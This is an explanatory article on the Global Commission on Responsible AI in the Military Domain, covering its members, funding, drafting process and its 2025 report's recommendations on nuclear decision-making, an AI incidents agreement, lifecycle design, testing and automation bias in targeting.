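# The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain: its members, its 2025 report and what governments did with it

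## How the commission was set up, who sat on it and how it wrote its report

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) was an international panel that advised governments, armed forces and companies on the military use of AI. It had a chair, 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. The Dutch foreign ministry launched it in February 2023, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran its secretariat. The commission published its one main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025 and closed the same month. The report's main advice is to build legal and ethical compliance into a military AI system from the first planning stage.

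### Military AI and the law of war

Military AI includes more than autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Armed forces can also use AI to process intelligence, support command decisions and plan equipment maintenance, as the Dutch defence and foreign ministers wrote in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A decision support system, for instance, analyses data and recommends an action, such as striking a particular building, to an officer who decides. The software shapes what the officer sees, even though no weapon involved is autonomous. The commission's 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, divides military AI into operational uses, such as warfighting and intelligence,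 and administrative uses, such as logistics and training.

International law already applies to military uses of AI. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may use force, and international humanitarian law governs conduct once fighting has begun. Under humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. In its UN paper, GC REAIM called existing law "a solid foundation" for regulating AI.

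Applying that law is harder. Machine learning, the technique behind most recent AI, finds patterns in large amounts of data. In their foreword to the commission's report, the Dutch ministers said this can fail in war if the training data doesn't match the situation on the ground or if an enemy manipulates the system. An officer looking at a list of recommended targets may be unable to notice either problem.

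### The summits, and why the Dutch wanted a commission as well

A parliamentary motion of April 2019 led the Dutch government to start an international dialogue on new military technology, and the government chose AI as the subject. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) followed in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. States lead these summits, but companies, academics and civil society groups take part. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries came to The Hague, and 80 countries sent delegations, according to the ministers' report to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023).

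The summit produced a Call to Action, which asks states to keep the dialogue open to all these groups, support research and training, and write national strategies for military AI. By June 2023 more than 50 states had endorsed it, including the United States and China, which the Dutch ministers called the two most important players. GC REAIM later counted 58 endorsing states.

When the commission first met, governments already had a forum for discussing whether to ban autonomous weapons. Since 2016 a group of government experts has discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Dutch ministers told parliament that REAIM was broader than that group's mandate and was not an alternative place to negotiate or decide on autonomous weapons.

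Seoul hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. Its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, is non-binding but more specific than the Call to Action. According to a summary by HCSS (2024), it covers compliance with international law, human responsibility and accountability, reliable systems, appropriate human involvement and better explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system gave a particular output. Sixty-one states backed the Blueprint at the closing session, though the commission's report gives the number as 63. Zena Assaad, one of the commission's experts, noted in *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* that about 30 other states, including China, sent a representative but did not endorse it. The list of supporters was slightly longer than after the first summit, but it no longer included China, one of the two states that mattered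 most to the organisers.

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced the commission on the second day of the Hague summit. Its task was to raise awareness, clarify how to define military AI, work out how states and companies could develop, manufacture and deploy it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an internal memo from that April, said more bluntly that the commission would advise on the most effective regulation of military AI. The mission statement that HCSS later published does not mention regulation. It says the commission's purpose, for an initial two years, is to promote "mutual awareness and understanding" among the communities working on the subject, and so to support the development of norms and consistent policy. The change may be one of tone, since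 the commission was still to recommend governance mechanisms. But it fits the caution in the April memo, where officials wrote that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them.

### The chair and the 17 commissioners

The commission's chair was Byung-se Yun, a career diplomat who became South Korea's foreign minister, serving from March 2013 to June 2017. HCSS's biography also lists him as chairman of the Seoul International Law Academy, which later helped to host one of the commission's meetings. Yun wrote in the report's foreword that he was asked to chair the commission in early 2024, about a year after its launch.

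Several pages from 2024 call Yun a co-chair, including Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024). HCSS also called Yun a co-chair in its news items and on its *GC REAIM World Map*. None of these sources names a second chair, and the final report has only one. The most likely explanation is that the ministry planned a second post and never filled it, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

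The table gives each commissioner's affiliation and region as HCSS listed them.

| Commissioner | Affiliation | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Patricia Adusei-Poku | Ghana Data Protection Commission | Africa |
| Saeed Aldhaheri | University of Dubai | Middle East and North Africa |
| Nehal Bhuta | University of Edinburgh | Europe |
| Thompson Chengeta | Liverpool John Moores University | Africa |
| Mary (Missy) Cummings | George Mason University | North America |
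| Denise Garcia | Northeastern University | Latin America |
| Michael Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | North America |
| Pak Shun Ng | Singapore Ministry of Defence | Asia |
| Mary Ellen O'Connell | University of Notre Dame | North America |
| Kenneth Payne | none listed | Europe |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Asia |
| Stuart Russell | University of California | North America |
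| Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft University of Technology | Europe |
| Jimena Viveros Alvarez | IQuilibriumAI | Central America |
| Toby Walsh | UNSW AI Institute, Australia | Oceania |
| Bruce Watson | National Security Centre of Excellence, Canada; African Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence | Africa |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Asia |

At least 13 of the 17 commissioners are academics. Ng, a brigadier general, is the only serving officer, and Adusei-Poku is the only regulator. The members from the United States and China are individual scholars who do not speak for their governments. None of the commissioners or expert advisers are from Russia.

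The commission is less regionally diverse when its members are counted by where they work. HCSS counted Garcia for Latin America and Chengeta for Africa, but Garcia works at a university in Boston and Chengeta at one in Liverpool. Five of the 17 members work at American universities.

Business is the larger gap in the membership. The ministers had promised parliament that the commission would have members from politics, policy, academia, business and civil society. The only company among the members' affiliations is IQuilibriumAI, which Viveros runs. No large AI developer or arms manufacturer had a seat, although the commission went on to write guidance for industry.

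The Expert Advisory Group was closer to the people who build and use these systems. According to the biographies in HCSS (2024), Roy Lindelauf leads the Data Science Center of Excellence at the Dutch defence ministry, and Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth is the Australian Army's technical director for AI. Two others, Giacomo Persi Paoli and Yasmin Afina, came from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Opinions in the group varied widely. One member, a self-described pacifist, would favour a total ban on military AI but thinks a ban improbable, and joined to help design safeguards instead. HCSS printed this member's statement under three different names, presumably by mistake.

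### How the ministry chose them

Edinburgh Law School reported that the foreign ministry had invited Bhuta, the only invitation that is documented. The school described the commissioners as about fifteen "notable thought leaders" with the "expertise and legitimacy" to speak on the commission's topics. Utrecht University's *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM* also gives expertise, in humanitarian law and AI, as the reason for her appointment to the advisory group. The Dutch ministers had told parliament in June 2023 that they would decide the membership and the exact task together with South Korea.

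No selection criteria are public beyond such descriptions. The ministry does not seem to have published an open call, a shortlist or the members' declarations of interest. This is fairly common for panels of this kind, but outsiders cannot check whether the ministry passed over people with inconvenient views.

HCSS included Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, among the European commissioners on its map. She does not appear in the final report or in HCSS's list of former members, and neither HCSS nor the ministry has explained why. That list is not reliable by itself, since it also omits Payne, who signed the report.

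### The secretariat and its money

HCSS ran the secretariat at the foreign ministry's request and assigned three staff to it. Michel Rademaker headed it, Tim Sweijs was scientific adviser, and Sofia Romansky coordinated the project and drafted the report.

The ministry was also one of the think tank's largest clients. In 2022 only the foreign and defence ministries paid HCSS more than 500,000 euros, according to its *Client Overview 2022* (2023). The Dutch police had joined them in the top band by the time of HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2025). Smaller clients in 2025 included the US Department of Defence, Microsoft and the Korea Foundation. Part of the Dutch money comes from a four-year framework contract. In a written answer to a member of parliament, foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra said the contract was worth 2 million euros a year, half from each ministry. HCSS receives 40 per cent,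 or about 800,000 euros a year, and the rest goes to the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch think tank. According to the same exchange, no foreign ministry officials were on secondment at HCSS (Van Houwelingen and Hoekstra, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, 2023).

None of these figures covers the commission alone, and its budget is not public. GC REAIM listed think tanks, universities and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office among the outside bodies that took part in or supported its meetings and other activities. The UK office also supported the experts' policy notes. Critics in the Dutch press had already questioned how open HCSS was about its clients. HCSS responded by promising a yearly client list and insisted that its research is fully independent.

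### From Washington to The Hague

The commissioners first met in person almost 17 months after the launch. They gathered in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2024, around that year's NATO summit, with the Brookings Institution as partner. On 10 July, HCSS held a symposium with a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, to test preliminary conclusions with local specialists (HCSS, 2024). Later meetings roughly followed this pattern of closed talks and a wider event.

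The second meeting took place in Seoul on 11 September 2024, the day after the REAIM summit there ended. Yun's law academy supported the meeting, according to HCSS's *Second GC REAIM Meeting Seoul, South Korea*. At the summit, the commission had organised three sessions, and commissioners had led the table discussions at a working lunch for heads of delegation. GC REAIM also wrote that it contributed to the Blueprint for Action, a text that governments were about to endorse. The commission gave those governments its own advice a year later.

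By November the commission had divided its work into workstreams, which eight commissioners led or co-led: Bhuta, Chengeta, Garcia, O'Connell, Russell, van den Hoven, Viveros and Watson. At its third meeting, from 12 to 14 November in Stellenbosch, South Africa, the commission brought together the workstreams' results and set a work plan for the following year. South Africa's deputy defence minister opened the meeting. Afterwards the secretariat wrote in HCSS's *Third GC REAIM Meeting Stellenbosch, South Africa* (2024) that the commission's "perceived legitimacy" had "increased significantly". The only evidence it offered was the commission's part in the Blueprint.

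A drafting committee of five commissioners (Chengeta, Garcia, Horowitz, van den Hoven and Viveros) shaped the structure and content of the report. Three of the experts, Assaad, Dorsey and Ariel Conn, reviewed the text throughout. The advisory group also wrote 19 policy notes, which HCSS began to release in spring 2025. In the first, Edson Prestes, Nayat Sanchez-Pi and Maria Vanina Martinez argued for exact definitions and a structured taxonomy of AI. The commission took up the idea in its classification of military uses.

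In February and March 2025 the commission put its work through red teaming, in which outsiders attack work to find its weak points. The fourth meeting was held in Abu Dhabi from 6 to 8 May. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a local think tank, hosted it with British support, and members worked on the draft, according to HCSS's *Fourth GC REAIM Meeting Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates* (2025). On 23 June the secretariat invited military attachés from NATO members and partner countries to discuss governance with the commission, an event announced as *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (HCSS, 2025). The fifth and last meeting began the next day in The Hague, again alongside a NATO summit. HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague* reports that the secretariat was finalising the text by then.

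The last step before publication was a "silent procedure" in July and August 2025. In diplomacy, this usually means that a text circulates and stands unless someone objects by a deadline. The report's acknowledgements do not make clear whether ministries could object in this way or only comment. HCSS announced the report on 24 September. According to the Dutch ministers' letter, it was published on 23 September and the prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented it to the UN General Assembly.

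### How independent was it?

According to GC REAIM, the report reflects the "independent judgement" of the chair and commissioners, who are solely responsible for it. The Dutch ministers also described the members to parliament as independent. Yet ten ministries from six countries sent comments during the red teaming or the silent procedure: the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the defence ministries of Singapore and Kenya. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are the past and future hosts of the REAIM summits. The United Kingdom had supported the work, and Singapore's defence ministry employed one of the commissioners.

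There is a good case for letting officials comment. Much of what armed forces do with AI is secret, and a panel made up mostly of professors could easily recommend a test or an approval step that no military could carry out. Officials who run procurement and legal reviews can catch such mistakes. Comments also came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (an advocacy group), the NATO Innovation Fund and two individuals, Rosanna Fanni and Heidy Khlaaf.

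The case against the report's independence begins before anyone commented on the draft. A sponsor that picks the members, the secretariat and the topic has little need to edit the text. The phrase "responsible AI in the military domain" implies that armies will use AI, and the Dutch had left autonomous weapons to another forum. The sponsor also had its own interests: in a December 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers wrote that the Netherlands was investing in military AI so as not to fall behind, and that its coordinating role in REAIM increased its diplomatic and strategic influence. Late in the process, ministries with forces to equip read the draft, but the list of those who commented includes no ministry from China, Russia or the United States. Any effect the comments had on the text would therefore have moved it towards the views of a group of friendly middle powers.

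The commission's position on nuclear weapons offers a partial test of whether any ministry softened the report, because the commission described its thinking on the subject before it had finished. In its UN paper, GC REAIM raised concerns about building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and reported that "a number of" commissioners and experts saw a red line there. The September report sets a narrower limit: humans must make the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but AI could still help with early warning or communications. The commission also asked for a legally binding commitment, which is a strong demand. Only some members had held the stricter view, so disagreement among lawyers, engineers and a general could have produced the narrower limit without any ministry's influence.

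There is no sign that a government dictated the report, but there is ample reason to think that governments set the limits within which the commission wrote it. Judging whether the comments weakened the report or just made it more practical would require the comments themselves and the drafts from before and after each round, which neither the commission nor the ministries have published. The acknowledgements combine both rounds in one list, so readers can't tell which ministry responded to which draft. The comments made the report more practical if officials mostly corrected descriptions of military procedure, but weakened it if the commission turned duties into options after a ministry objected and did not act on Red Cross requests for firmer language. The Dutch ministries' share of those papers may be obtainable, since a request under the country's open-government law made the HCSS framework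 contract public.

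## What the report asks states to agree and build

GC REAIM arranged its advice in four layers. The first contains three guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses military AI. The second contains five core recommendations, which the commission considered its highest priorities. The third covers activities throughout a system's life, such as testing and record-keeping, and the fourth gives separate guidance to armed forces, policymakers and companies. GC REAIM deliberately repeated many points across layers. The layers are a poor guide to importance, because one of the report's largest requests, a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, appears only in the guidance for policymakers.

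### The principles and core recommendations

The first principle requires military AI to comply with international law, with widely shared ethical principles as a guide. The second requires a structured design and testing process, so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions stays with "human operators". The third requires institutions to train and support people so that they can make informed decisions about the systems they use.

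Few governments would object to any of this, and GC REAIM presents the principles as part of an emerging consensus. But read literally, the word "operators" in the second principle places responsibility on the person using the system. Elsewhere in the report, the commission describes responsibility as shared by commanders, developers and officials, and warns against leaving end-users to cope with flaws they cannot fix. By "operators", it probably just meant humans as opposed to machines.

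The core recommendations have no deadlines and few measures of success, so the right-hand column of this table lists what would count as completing each one, inferred from its wording.

| Core recommendation | Who must act | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethics and international law | States, armed forces and developers | Detailed rules that identify unlawful uses, with technical and operational guidelines |
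| Agree that humans decide on nuclear use | Nuclear-armed states above all | A treaty or national declarations, depending on how one reads the text |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Each state | Policies in force on training, testing, legal evaluation and risk assessment |
| Establish a permanent dialogue | States, with industry and civil society | Regular meetings with a lasting institutional home |
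| Develop an expert network | States and the institutions that would host it | A working hub that gives states advice and shared records |

A state could claim it has already carried out the first recommendation, since the law applies whether or not anyone reaffirms it. It is harder to translate general rules into a list of things a particular system may not do.

### Who decides on nuclear use

The nuclear recommendation is the most specific of the five, but its heading and text conflict. In the heading, GC REAIM asks states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. It then accepts "either national policy declarations or an international agreement" in the text below.

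A national policy declaration usually creates no legal duty. A government announces how it intends to behave, and its successor can announce something else. The commission does not mention that a declaration can sometimes be binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding, because France intended them to be. A president who made a similar pledge about human control could create a legal duty without a treaty, but a paragraph in a defence strategy probably would not.

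An international agreement would be legally binding if states wrote it as a treaty. Each party could then hold the others to it, and leaving would normally require formal notice. But a treaty would take years to negotiate and would bind only the states that joined. The commission's text does not rule out a purely political agreement instead.

If declarations are enough, much of the recommendation was already in place when the commission made it. In a footnote, GC REAIM writes that France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States "have all committed" through national, bilateral or multilateral agreements. The two sources it cites do not cover all five countries.

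For France, the United Kingdom and the United States, the commission relies on *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), their working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In it, the three states also reaffirmed an earlier statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The paper is a joint statement of policy that carries some diplomatic weight, but it is not a treaty.

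The evidence for China comes from a meeting in Lima in November 2024, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. But affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it. Biden left office two months later, and nothing in the statement binds his successor.

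Neither source contains a Russian commitment. Russia joined the other four powers in the January 2022 statement that the working paper reaffirms, but that statement was about avoiding nuclear war and did not mention AI. Russia may have made a suitable pledge elsewhere, but the footnote does not cite one. The footnote also leaves out the other nuclear-armed states: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

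The commission's recommendation covers only the leader's choice, so even a binding promise from all nine would leave out the other steps in the process. Satellites and radars detect something, analysts or software judge whether it is an attack, and staff prepare options before the leader chooses. A communications network then carries the order.

GC REAIM saw advantages and dangers in using AI for the other steps. Faster data processing could give leaders more warning and more time to think. But an enemy could feed false signals to an AI component, especially if the command system is connected to wider networks and has no backup. If AI speeds up military operations, a state may also fear losing its arsenal in a sudden attack and feel pressed to strike first. The commission doubted that current AI could make battlefields radically transparent, though it reported fears that far more capable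 systems might one day locate missile submarines and threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

The commission's account of decision support systems shows that human approval may be a weak safeguard. It describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning would formally be in control, but might have no practical way to question the warning.

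In the UN paper, some members favoured a stricter line against any AI in nuclear command, control and communications. That would close this gap, but it would also give up possible gains in early warning and require governments to agree on what counts as AI in systems that have long included automation. The commission did not ask for anything in between, such as human checks on warning data before it reaches a leader. It also proposed no way to verify the narrower promise, although launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

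In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, Izumi Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, urged states to take up AI and nuclear weapons in every available forum, including the General Assembly and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the General Assembly, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

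### A permanent dialogue and a network of experts

The commission wanted the REAIM summits to become a yearly meeting and then a permanent institution, housed in an existing secretariat or in the UN. Working groups would cover subjects such as autonomous weapons, intelligence, cyber operations and decision support systems. States could also use the forum to exchange good practice, practise handling crises and learn from civilian AI governance. The commission suggested that if states agreed on a red line, the forum could lead to a formal mechanism for applying it.

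Yearly meetings would be more frequent than the first two summits, which were 19 months apart. The commission left open where to hold the dialogue, a choice that involves a trade-off. Holding it at the UN would reach far more governments. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, while about 60 endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. But in a UN body, companies and campaign groups could easily lose the role they have at REAIM. If the new forum worked by consensus, a single state could also block any decision. Nakamitsu called the proposal "especially welcome" and noted that the Secretary-General had recommended something similar.

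The expert network would advise states, particularly those with little expertise of their own. A central hub would coordinate specialists from different regions, and the network would keep shared records of definitions, testing standards, national policies and AI incidents. Armed forces would assess their own readiness and review one another's.

For a database of military AI capabilities, GC REAIM suggested that entries on weapons should describe the system's code, its known risks and how forces deploy it. Militaries are unlikely to share such secrets with an international hub. In its UN paper, GC REAIM had recognised that many states resist outside scrutiny of their military technology and promised strategies for overcoming such barriers, but the final proposal does not specify who could read the entries or what states could withhold. A repository of definitions and published policies looks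 feasible, and perhaps so does one of incidents that are already public.

The commission also supported a military counterpart to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up that panel by consensus to assess the evidence on AI and publish annual summaries, but limited it to non-military matters. A military panel would give governments a common account of what the technology can do, which would be useful because so many claims come from manufacturers. But its members would have to rely largely on public evidence unless governments shared secret test results. The commission did not explain how the military panel would differ from the expert network, or whether the network could do both jobs.

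### An agreement to prevent incidents

GC REAIM asked states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement, with some transparency about military AI in peacetime. The aim is to stop an accident or a misunderstood action from turning into a war. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of accidents between their forces in the 1960s. That agreement drew on civilian practice to set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they met.

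The commission credits the naval agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes, citing an article that commissioner Michael Horowitz wrote with Lauren Kahn. The commission thinks the agreement worked because it dealt with one specific way that a war neither side wanted could start.

The comparison works well for uncrewed ships and aircraft. A drone boat that approaches a foreign destroyer creates much the same danger as a crewed vessel would. States could agree on minimum distances, warning signals and forbidden manoeuvres without seeing each other's software, because the destroyer's crew can observe whether the boat follows the rules.

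It works less well for AI that other states cannot observe. A navy can photograph a ship that comes too close, but it cannot see what a decision support system recommended to an officer ashore. It also cannot tell whether a human or an algorithm chose a course, or whether the same craft will behave differently after a software update. GC REAIM lists opacity and unpredictable outputs among the common limitations of machine learning, so even the owner may be unable to explain an incident. A captain in 1972 could just obey a new rule, but a state that promises its AI will act in "stable, predictable ways" first needs tests that can show it does.

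The 1972 agreement also had only two parties, both with large navies and a shared fear of nuclear war, whereas the commission addressed its proposal to states in general. It might be better to start with a small group of countries whose forces often encounter each other.

GC REAIM's earlier UN paper mentioned a more limited "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" to reduce miscalculation among AI-enabled autonomous systems, which was closer to the naval original. The report extends the idea to military AI generally, including systems whose conduct other states cannot observe, but offers no method of verification.

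### A framework convention or soft law

For the longer term, GC REAIM described two possible routes, a framework convention or soft law. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for adding detailed rules later, like the UN climate convention. Soft law consists of commitments that do not legally bind states. The model for this route is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which comes with a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it. States would begin with talks on turning shared principles into measurable practices.

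The commission did not choose between them and asked states only to "consider" such mechanisms. Its UN paper suggests a reason, describing binding regimes as "challenging for general purpose technologies", though it also saw possible lessons in the monitoring and enforcement of successful arms control. A treaty can forbid a particular missile and inspectors can count missiles, but a military may use the same AI model to sort both spare parts and targets.

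Soft law with peer review therefore seems the more realistic first step. It could cover more uses of AI, and governments could revise it as the technology changes. But a state can endorse the principles, publish a flattering assessment of itself and carry on as before. A framework convention would give states firmer duties, but its early text might add little to existing law.

### Autonomous weapons

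Nakamitsu credited the report with red lines, including one "prohibiting the use of AI to autonomously select and engage targets", but the commission sets out no such prohibition in the report. The closest wording is in a survey of other organisations' initiatives, which quotes the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI's call for red lines around unlawful uses, "including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously". The commission called this view notable but did not adopt it as a recommendation.

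Nakamitsu also mentioned AI that undermines human rights and democratic principles. That point comes from the same survey, where the commission described the Center for AI and Digital Policy's call to ban such systems.

The commission considered autonomous weapons a high priority for governance. It gave weapons and the vehicles that carry them the highest rating on all four of its criteria: how far they differ from civilian AI, how much harm a failure could do, how heavily they depend on machine learning and how far problems could spread to other activities. Its examples include Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radars, and the close-in guns that more than 40 states have used since the 1980s to protect ships from missiles. These guns can detect and destroy a target without further human action. A ban using the advisory body's wording could cover these guns, which may be one reason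 the commission did not propose it.

The commission relied on existing humanitarian law, under which an AI weapon would be unlawful if it caused unnecessary suffering, if its users could not direct it at a military target or limit its effects, or if it caused widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The report asks states to review new weapons against these rules before using them. For lawful systems, the amount of human oversight would depend on the task. The commission reported concerns that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity, but did not base a general prohibition on them.

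Some of the criticism in the report is poorly supported. The commission wrote that researchers had established a "war bias" in autonomous weapons, but the study it cites is about language models in military and diplomatic decision-making.

The final report softens the UN paper's warning about swarms of anti-personnel weapons but is more critical of AI targeting. In the UN paper, GC REAIM warned that such swarms risked becoming "a new category of weapons of mass destruction". The final report, in September, referred to concerns about technologies with effects on that scale. The UN paper also suggested that AI could improve accuracy and help forces comply with humanitarian law. The final report repeats this as a theoretical possibility but adds that there is little evidence of AI targeting reducing civilian harm, and that forces using it have repeatedly failed to meet their legal obligations.

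At least two commissioners supported a ban on AI weapons in 2023. Stuart Russell called for one in *Nature*, and Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that law and ethics required one. Both later signed the report, which leaves the question of a ban to existing talks and a possible working group of the new dialogue.

Published criticism of the commission's proposals is hard to find, and so are replies to it. Nakamitsu encouraged the commission to focus on carrying out its recommendations, but the commission had already closed, so its members can now answer objections only as individuals.

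## What the report tells armed forces and companies to do

GC REAIM's central idea, responsibility by design, is that anything that ought to be the case when forces use an AI system "must be actively designed for" throughout the system's life. For example, if an officer ought to be free in practice to reject a target that software proposes, the designers have to make the software show the evidence behind the proposal, and the planners have to leave the officer time to read it. The army also has to teach its officers to disagree with the software and must not penalise them for being slow.

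The 2026 summit text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also uses the phrase. The commission's version of the procedure behind the phrase has nine stages and five continuous activities.

### A targeting system in nine stages

GC REAIM took the stages from a 2024 framework by a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body. They can overlap or change order. The five activities continue through all of them:

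- evaluating legal, ethical and policy requirements
- recording who is responsible and passing on knowledge
- training people and fitting the system to them
- testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system works as specified and suits its intended use
- assessing risks

The five activities matter more than the lifecycle stages. The British defence ministry, for instance, does not organise its AI rules by stage, but the commission thinks the activities apply there too.

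The commission's two-part case study covers decision support systems, which can describe a situation, predict how it will develop or recommend a course of action. Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually deploying one that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Armed forces reportedly also use such systems widely in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

The table below follows an imaginary system that scans drone images and proposes targets to an officer through nine stages taken from the IEEE framework. The other entries in the table apply the commission's general advice to this example. The case study explains the risks but does not follow a system through the stages.

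| Stage | What to decide | Record | Who answers | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Which targets the system may propose, and where | Purpose, excluded uses, legal duties | Officials who approve the requirement | A purpose so broad that no use counts as misuse |
| Research and development | Which data to train on | Data sources, model versions, design changes | Developers | Nobody can say where the images came from |
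| Procurement | Whether the product suits this force | Contract, supplier's test results | Acquisition body | The supplier withholds error rates |
| TEVV | How many errors are acceptable in the place of use | Test conditions, results, failures | Official who accepts the results | Errors rise when the terrain changes |
| Education, training and human-system integration | What users must know and see | Training and exercise results | Commander in charge of training | Trainees approve obvious mistakes |
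| Political and strategic considerations | Whether to accept the remaining risk | Signed authorisation with limits | Ministers and top commanders | Leaders cannot describe how the system fails |
| Operational command and control | Which operations may use it, and when to suspend it | Orders, updates, performance data | Operational commander | Accuracy drops after an update |
| Tactical use | Whether to strike this target | Proposal, evidence, officer's reasons | Approving officer and commander | Officers approve almost everything in seconds |
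| Review, reuse or retirement | Whether to keep, change or scrap it | After-action review, disposal record | Command that owns the system | The same error keeps returning |

### Legal review and records

The most important decision, what the system may be used for, comes before anyone writes code. A ministry that orders software simply to "support targeting" hasn't ruled out any kind of targeting. GC REAIM wants legal and ethical experts involved at this point, with a plan for meeting each obligation throughout the system's life. For example, the plan might rule out using the system in cities until separate tests are complete.

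Existing law may not require states to review software that only makes recommendations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a state could argue that such software is none of these. GC REAIM considers these legal reviews valuable but possibly insufficient, because companies now do so much of the development. It asks for evaluations before deployment that also cover ethical and operational risks, and it wants states to make suppliers show early on, as part of procurement, how they have reduced those risks.

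The commission wants each decision to leave a record, through a formal map of who is responsible for what and an audit trail covering the system's whole lifecycle. The trail would log the points where humans intervened, the model's settings, the training and validation data, software patches, the circumstances of use and the system's outputs. Civilian developers already write model cards, which summarise a model's performance and limits, and datasheets, which describe where its data came from. The commission thinks these are not enough for military use, where much of the content is secret and enemies will try to deceive the system. Commanders would also need qualified people to explain the documents in time.

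These records matter because the law can leave nobody personally liable. Suppose the software mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike in good faith, and civilians die. To convict the officer, a prosecutor would have to prove the officer's state of mind. Commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but GC REAIM insists that this doctrine applies to human subordinates, not software. International law does not make the supplier directly liable either, though the state remains responsible for breaches by its forces. With a full audit trail, investigators could at least tell whether the officer ignored a warning or never saw one, and whether a tester had found the same error a year earlier.

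### Testing for the place of use

GC REAIM asks states to invest in enough testing that decision-makers can trust an AI system as much as a comparable system without AI. It also calls for checks after significant updates, more frequent tests of systems that learn while in use, and legal audits after deployment in case the law has changed.

A system can mislead its users in a new place even if its accuracy stays the same. The following calculation, which is not from GC REAIM's report, illustrates this with a hypothetical system that catches 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of all other objects.

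| | Few real targets | Many real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scanned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real targets among them | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 1,900 |
| Wrong flags | 198 | 160 |
| Total flags | 293 | 2,060 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 8% |

An army that tests the system on a range full of tanks will find that 92% of its flags are right. In a town where one object in a hundred is a real target, the same software is wrong in about two flags out of three, because the 2% of harmless objects it flags by mistake outnumber the real targets. That 2% would probably rise as well, since a town contains vehicles and buildings that the range did not.

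The two accuracy figures alone would hide this, so testers also have to report how common real targets were in the test. They should repeat the calculation for each place where commanders plan to use the system.

### The officer who approves the target

In the town, the approving officer has to find 198 mistakes among 293 proposals. According to the commission's case study, people do this badly because of automation bias, which is most dangerous at the tactical stage, when time is short. An officer who trained on the range has also learned to expect the software to be right nearly every time.

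Anchoring begins earlier, when the software gives a first estimate, such as the number of civilian casualties. If the estimate is two and later footage shows a family returning home, planners may raise it too little because the first figure still influences them. Deskilling takes much longer. Commanders who rely on software for years may lose the ability to judge unaided whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and no one might notice until jamming or a fault disables the software.

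GC REAIM recommends training that teaches people to recognise bias and keeps them practising their own skills. It also recommends policies that leave judgements about proportionality to humans, and suggests standards like "human readiness levels", which rate how ready a system is for people to use. The commission gives no figures for how much any of this helps. An army could test this fairly easily by planting wrong proposals in exercises and counting how many its officers approve.

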